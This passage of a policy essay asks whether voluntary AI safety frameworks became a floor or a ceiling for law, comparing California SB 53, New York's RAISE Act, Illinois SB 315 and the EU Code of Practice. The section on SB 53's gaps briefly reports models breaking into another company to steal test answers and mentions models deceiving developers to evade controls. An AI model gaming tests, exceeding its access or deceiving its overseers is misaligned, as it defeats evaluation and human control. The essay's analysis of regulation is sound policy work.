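2. The reviewer follows a written rule that forbids release below the standard and permits it above.
3. The reviewer has no binding rule, but must publish an estimate of the risk and the reasons for the decision.

Reviewers could also demand extra safeguards. If people tend to treat a written minimum as a maximum, reviewers with the rule should ask for fewer extras once a model meets the standard.

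Including both kinds of model matters because a rule might make people more careful about one and less careful about the other. Suppose the first two groups approve the following shares of releases.

| | Models with inadequate safeguards | Models that just meet the standard |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 30% | 50% |
| Written rule | 5% | 80% |

These invented results would confirm what both sides believe. Suppose also that the expected harm from a release is 10 units if its safeguards are inadequate and 2 units if they just meet the standard. If half of 100 proposed releases had inadequate safeguards, the rule would cut the harm from 200 to 105, even though reviewers would approve slightly more releases. If only 10 of the 100 had inadequate safeguards, the rule would raise the harm from 120 to 149, because it would prevent few bad releases and lead reviewers to approve many more moderately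 risky ones.

Whether written permission increases risk could depend on how often developers want to release models with inadequate safeguards. A rule would do the most good at a reckless company and might do harm at one that was already cautious. This fits the model of compensation, in which a rule helps only if it is stricter than the developer's own choice. A study of cautious companies could therefore be right to find that rules increase risk, even if a study of reckless ones rightly found the opposite.

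The experiment could be small if the effects were this big. With about 40 reviewers in each group, each judging one model that just met the standard, it would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in approvals from 50% to 80%. Smaller effects would require many more people. Comparing real releases would take years because frontier developers make so few major ones, and those releases would differ in too many other ways.

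The biggest problem is that reviewers wouldn't be risking anything. This matters because, in the day-care research, parents who faced a real fine came late more often, while people who only imagined one expected to be late less often. A company could get more realistic evidence from the small decisions it makes every week, such as which internal systems an AI agent may use. It could randomly assign some teams to follow a written rule and ask the others to record a judgement in each case. An outside evaluator could then count how often each group gave agents more access than they needed, and how often something went wrong.

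## Whether company rules become official policy

Hubinger hoped, and Campos feared, that governments would copy the companies' rules. Within three years of Anthropic's first policy, three American states and the European Union had copied them in some form. Williams and Freund note that the company frameworks served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU.

A government can copy a company's rule in three different ways. It can require companies to publish a framework. It can also require them to follow that framework, which makes it illegal for a company to break its own rule. Or it can set the standard itself, either by deciding what risk is acceptable or by keeping the power to reject the company's decision about that.

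Suppose a company's rule allows it to release a model that gives a novice less than a 10% chance of building a biological weapon. If the law only requires the company to publish its rule, it can still release a model at 12%. If the law also requires the company to follow its rule, that release is illegal, but the company can make it legal by first raising its limit to 15%. If the state sets a limit of 1%, the company must meet that limit even if its own rule allows more.

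The laws below mostly give legal force to whatever limit each company has chosen, for as long as the company keeps that limit. None of them adopts the company's 10% as the state's own limit, which would make the critics' prediction come fully true.

### Three states and the European Union

California acted first with *SB 53* (2025), which applies its main duties to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by *S. 8828*, imposes nearly identical duties. Illinois followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which adds a yearly independent audit.

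The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

| | Kind of duty | Who sets the threshold | If a company weakens its framework | Maximum penalty | Status at the end of 2026 |
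|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow | The company | It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish and follow | The company | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Publish and follow, with an audit | The company | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
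| EU, Code of Practice | Follow a framework that meets a general legal standard | The company, but the regulator can challenge it | It must explain the change to the regulator and keep the framework up to the state of the art | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties began in August 2025, and the Act allows fines from August 2026 |

New York's governor signed the state's amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, making Illinois the first state to require outside safety audits of frontier models (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The Illinois penalties in the table come from the version of SB 315 that the state Senate passed.

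### Who decides what risk is acceptable

In all three states, a framework must describe the capability thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" and how the company applies safeguards after testing a model. The laws don't specify how strong the safeguards must be or when a company must hold a model back. A company could probably comply by writing that it will decide by weighing the risks against the benefits, as long as its framework covered all ten required topics.

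The states do define what counts as a catastrophe. The frameworks must deal with any "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. But the laws don't specify an acceptable probability for such an incident, and "foreseeable and material" is no more precise than the "unlikely" that Campos criticized in Anthropic's first policy.

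The laws are firmer about the baseline. A company may disregard the risk from information if the public can already get similar information from "a source other than a foundation model". It therefore can't discount a risk just because a competitor's chatbot provides the same information, as it could if the information were in a textbook. Anthropic chose much the same baseline in 2023 to avoid a race to the bottom. The states have written one of the stricter ideas from company policies into law, whether or not they took it from Anthropic. But a framework can apparently still include a marginal-risk clause, because the company decides which safeguards to apply and when.

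The EU comes closest to setting its own standard. Its Code names four kinds of risk that every signatory must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company has to define measurable levels of risk, justify which levels it will accept, leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. It still chooses the limits itself, but it must show the whole framework to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission, of which the Office is part, can require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. The Code asks companies to publish only a summary of the framework, and only where publishing one helps to reduce the risks.

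### Changing the rule

The state laws let a company weaken its framework without anyone's approval. It could apparently change a threshold on 1 June, release a model under the new threshold on 2 June, and publish the new framework and its reasons on 1 July. The states copied the idea of a published framework but not the rule in Anthropic's first policy that changes had to appear in the public document before they took effect.

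On the day of release, the company must publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and what else it did to follow its framework. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although the law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The written justification it must later give for a change may also help critics, since the reason may be obviously bad. But the state has no power to reject a change over a bad justification.

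The EU's rule is tougher. A signatory must record how and why it changed its framework, send the new version to the AI Office within five business days, and keep the framework at least up to the state of the art. A company that dropped a safeguard its competitors still used would struggle to meet that standard. But if they all dropped it, the state of the art might fall too. The states' requirement to describe how a framework incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" has the same weakness, because the consensus would weaken if enough companies followed Anthropic in loosening their policies.

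### What it costs to break the rule

The state fines are small. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for the framework duty, takes in about $1.4 million a day, so California's maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of annual revenue, is about 11 days' revenue. California's total could be higher if a court counted several violations in one release, but the law doesn't specify how to count them.

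A company that would gain a lot from an early release might willingly pay such a fine. It would probably worry more about a public finding that it had broken the law, which could put off customers and give its critics better evidence than their own reading of the framework. Only the state attorney general can sue for the fine.

SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a suspected violation to the attorney general. Because breaking the company's framework is now a violation, these employees can report a missing safeguard outside the company. This makes the company's rule much easier to check than when it was voluntary.

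But some of the law's gaps come from the legislature's own definitions rather than from company thresholds. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 didn't cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, and that the law's author, Scott Wiener, considers the omission a mistake. Companies must report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve death, injury or a full-scale catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Models that break into another company to steal test answers, without injuring anyone, don't clearly fit any of these.

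### An accord with no legal force

Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that AI executives met President Trump in Washington in late September 2026 to endorse a federal approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

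Like the Illinois law, the accord calls for an outside auditor, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that ignored its auditor could face unpleasant consequences for breaking its promise to the president, but it would not be breaking the law.

The accord doesn't replace the state laws either. California's SB 53 yields to conflicting federal law, but a voluntary accord isn't federal law. Illinois lets developers comply with SB 315 by meeting equivalent federal rules, but only if those rules include incident reporting and independent audits at least as strict as the state's. If Congress passed such rules, companies could use them to satisfy the whole Illinois act. California offers this alternative only for incident reports, so developers would still have to follow a framework there unless a new federal law overrode that duty.

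### Floor or ceiling

Supporters hoped the voluntary rules would serve first as a testbed for regulation and then as its minimum standard, and California's SB 53 fits that hope well. Its findings state that the major developers have already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them report enough to protect the public. New York's legislators repeated this almost word for word. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states and that its supporters considered it a critical first step.

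Later laws have gone further in some ways. California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. New York is also creating an office that can write detailed rules and consider requiring companies to report or publish more, and Illinois added the audit. Because companies offer the same models everywhere, the strictest state's law can affect users in all the others. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a "de facto national compliance standard".

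Critics can point to what happened to stricter proposals in California. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 was weakened after the technology industry lobbied, losing provisions on safety and liability.

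New York gives the critics an even better example. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 also banned the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have been a standard set by the state, though a vague one. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" and agreed amendments with the legislature that brought the act closer to California's. California's law was supposed to set a minimum, but it ended up limiting how strict New York's would be. The amended act drops the ban. It also cuts the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

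Neither side's prediction fits the whole record, because New York weakened its law to match California's and Illinois then went beyond both. The critics are right that a weak law can make a stricter one harder to keep, but it is less clear that the companies' own policies were responsible. Newsom vetoed a strict bill in California even without SB 53 as an alternative, and lobbying might have weakened the later bills even if no company had published a framework.

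All three state laws also let the company decide how much risk is acceptable. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In Illinois, an auditor must say whether the company substantially complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework, but doesn't have to judge whether the thresholds are adequate, so a company with a careless rule could still get a perfect audit.

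An auditor could still help with disputes about a framework's wording, like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. The auditor would have to choose an interpretation and explain any material breach in a report that the company must publish, with redactions. The company picks and pays the auditor, but it can't make the payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

### Compliance as a defence

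Critics also fear that a company will defend itself against a lawsuit by saying that it followed its policy. The three state laws don't grant this defence. Each provides that its duties add to those under other laws and don't replace them. If a model causes an accident, victims can still sue for negligence where other law allows it, even if the developer followed its framework exactly.

A court might nevertheless take that compliance as evidence that the developer was careful. American courts generally let companies cite industry custom to show they took reasonable care, but don't have to accept it as sufficient proof. In 1932, a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most other tug operators didn't provide radios either, but the court said a whole industry can be too slow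 to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could likewise decide that the AI industry has been too slow to adopt a safeguard.

Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would shield a developer from liability for "critical harms" if it had published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a report on the release. The developer would lose this protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, but not through ordinary carelessness. The bill is separate from the similarly named SB 315.

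The developer would also set the thresholds in its protocol. For each one, it would only have to give an "illustrative summary" of what it "may" do if a model reached that threshold. A developer that promised very little could therefore keep its promise and owe the victims nothing.

The protection would cover only the worst accidents, because the bill defines critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A careless developer might have to pay after an accident that seriously injured 50 people but not after one that seriously injured 500.

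This bill is the clearest evidence that the critics' fear is realistic, because it would legally permit a company to impose a risk on others if the company followed its own rule. But the bill is a proposal, and the law Illinois enacted explicitly leaves other legal duties in place.

### Whether a duty to comply encourages weaker rules

If a company can be fined for breaking its own rule, it has a reason to write one that is hard to break. Suppose a precise rule earns a company 3 units a year in trust and better recruits, but carries a 10% chance that the company will break it. If a breach costs only embarrassment, worth 20 units, the expected cost is 2 and the company publishes the rule. If legal trouble raises the cost to 40, the expected cost is 4, and the company does better with a vaguer rule that nobody can show it has broken. (All these numbers are invented.)

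The law would then make companies follow their own rules more closely but promise less. Larger fines would lead them to promise even less unless the state also set a minimum standard. The EU partly does this by requiring companies to define risk levels in measurable terms, which makes a vague framework a compliance problem in itself. A lawyer would now advise against a rule like xAI's numerical limit on how often its models could lie, because the state might sue if the company released a model above that limit. A promise to keep dishonesty "appropriately low" would carry much less legal risk.

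Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, the month after SB 53 came into force. SB 53 may have added to the pressure for a looser policy but can't have started it, because Karnofsky had begun pushing for one about seven months before Newsom signed the law.

Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025 to meet SB 53, and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary safety policy. It could therefore loosen the voluntary policy without changing the compliance framework.

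Anthropic's policy helped inspire laws in several places, but the company rewrote it within months after the first of them took effect, and the pause commitment never became law. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the hardening claim.

The law can also set a minimum for the risks a company must address. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's new voluntary policy no longer lists radiological and nuclear risks or mentions cyber operations. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, so Anthropic's separate legal framework has to address them anyway.

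But having two documents may encourage a company to keep its more ambitious promises in the one that no court will enforce. To find out whether Anthropic did this, someone would have to compare the compliance framework with the last version of the old policy, promise by promise. If the framework covered the same subjects but left out most of the firm requirements, that would suggest the legal duty had encouraged weaker rules. The cause would be hard to prove, though, because Anthropic had other reasons for loosening its policy.

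Evidence about other companies is thin and mixed. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute found new and fuller frameworks, which suggests that the law hasn't simply scared companies into saying nothing. But some still lacked numerical thresholds, as we would expect if companies were writing more while avoiding promises that a court could test. Frameworks were often vague before the law existed, so we can't conclude from their vagueness now that the law caused it.

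A better test would be to count the firm promises and numerical limits in each framework before and after SB 53 took effect, and compare covered companies with those below the law's revenue threshold. There are so few companies that one or two could determine the result. Even so, if the covered companies removed numerical limits while the others kept them, that would suggest the law was the cause.

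### What would count for each view

The strongest evidence for the supporters would be a regulator rejecting a company's threshold. The AI Office could, for example, tell a signatory that its limit for biological weapons was too high and make it choose a lower one. That would show the voluntary rule had been a starting point for a stricter official one. The American states can't easily do the same. California's attorney general can sue a company for breaking its framework, but not for writing a bad one. New York's new office can write rules to implement the RAISE Act, but a court might have to decide whether those rules can set a minimum threshold.

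Much depends on how officials use their powers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and around the world. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex is an early test. If the attorney general accepted OpenAI's interpretation of its ambiguous wording simply because OpenAI wrote it, other companies would learn that ambiguity protects them. Enforcing the text as outsiders read it would give companies a reason to write more clearly or promise less.

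A finding that OpenAI had complied with SB 53 wouldn't prove the critics right, because it would only establish that the company followed its own rule. The critics would have a much stronger case if a court dismissed a negligence claim after a serious accident because the developer had stayed within its published threshold, or if an agency refused to consider a danger for the same reason. The company would then have decided how much risk other people had to accept, and the state would have gone along with that decision without setting its own limit.
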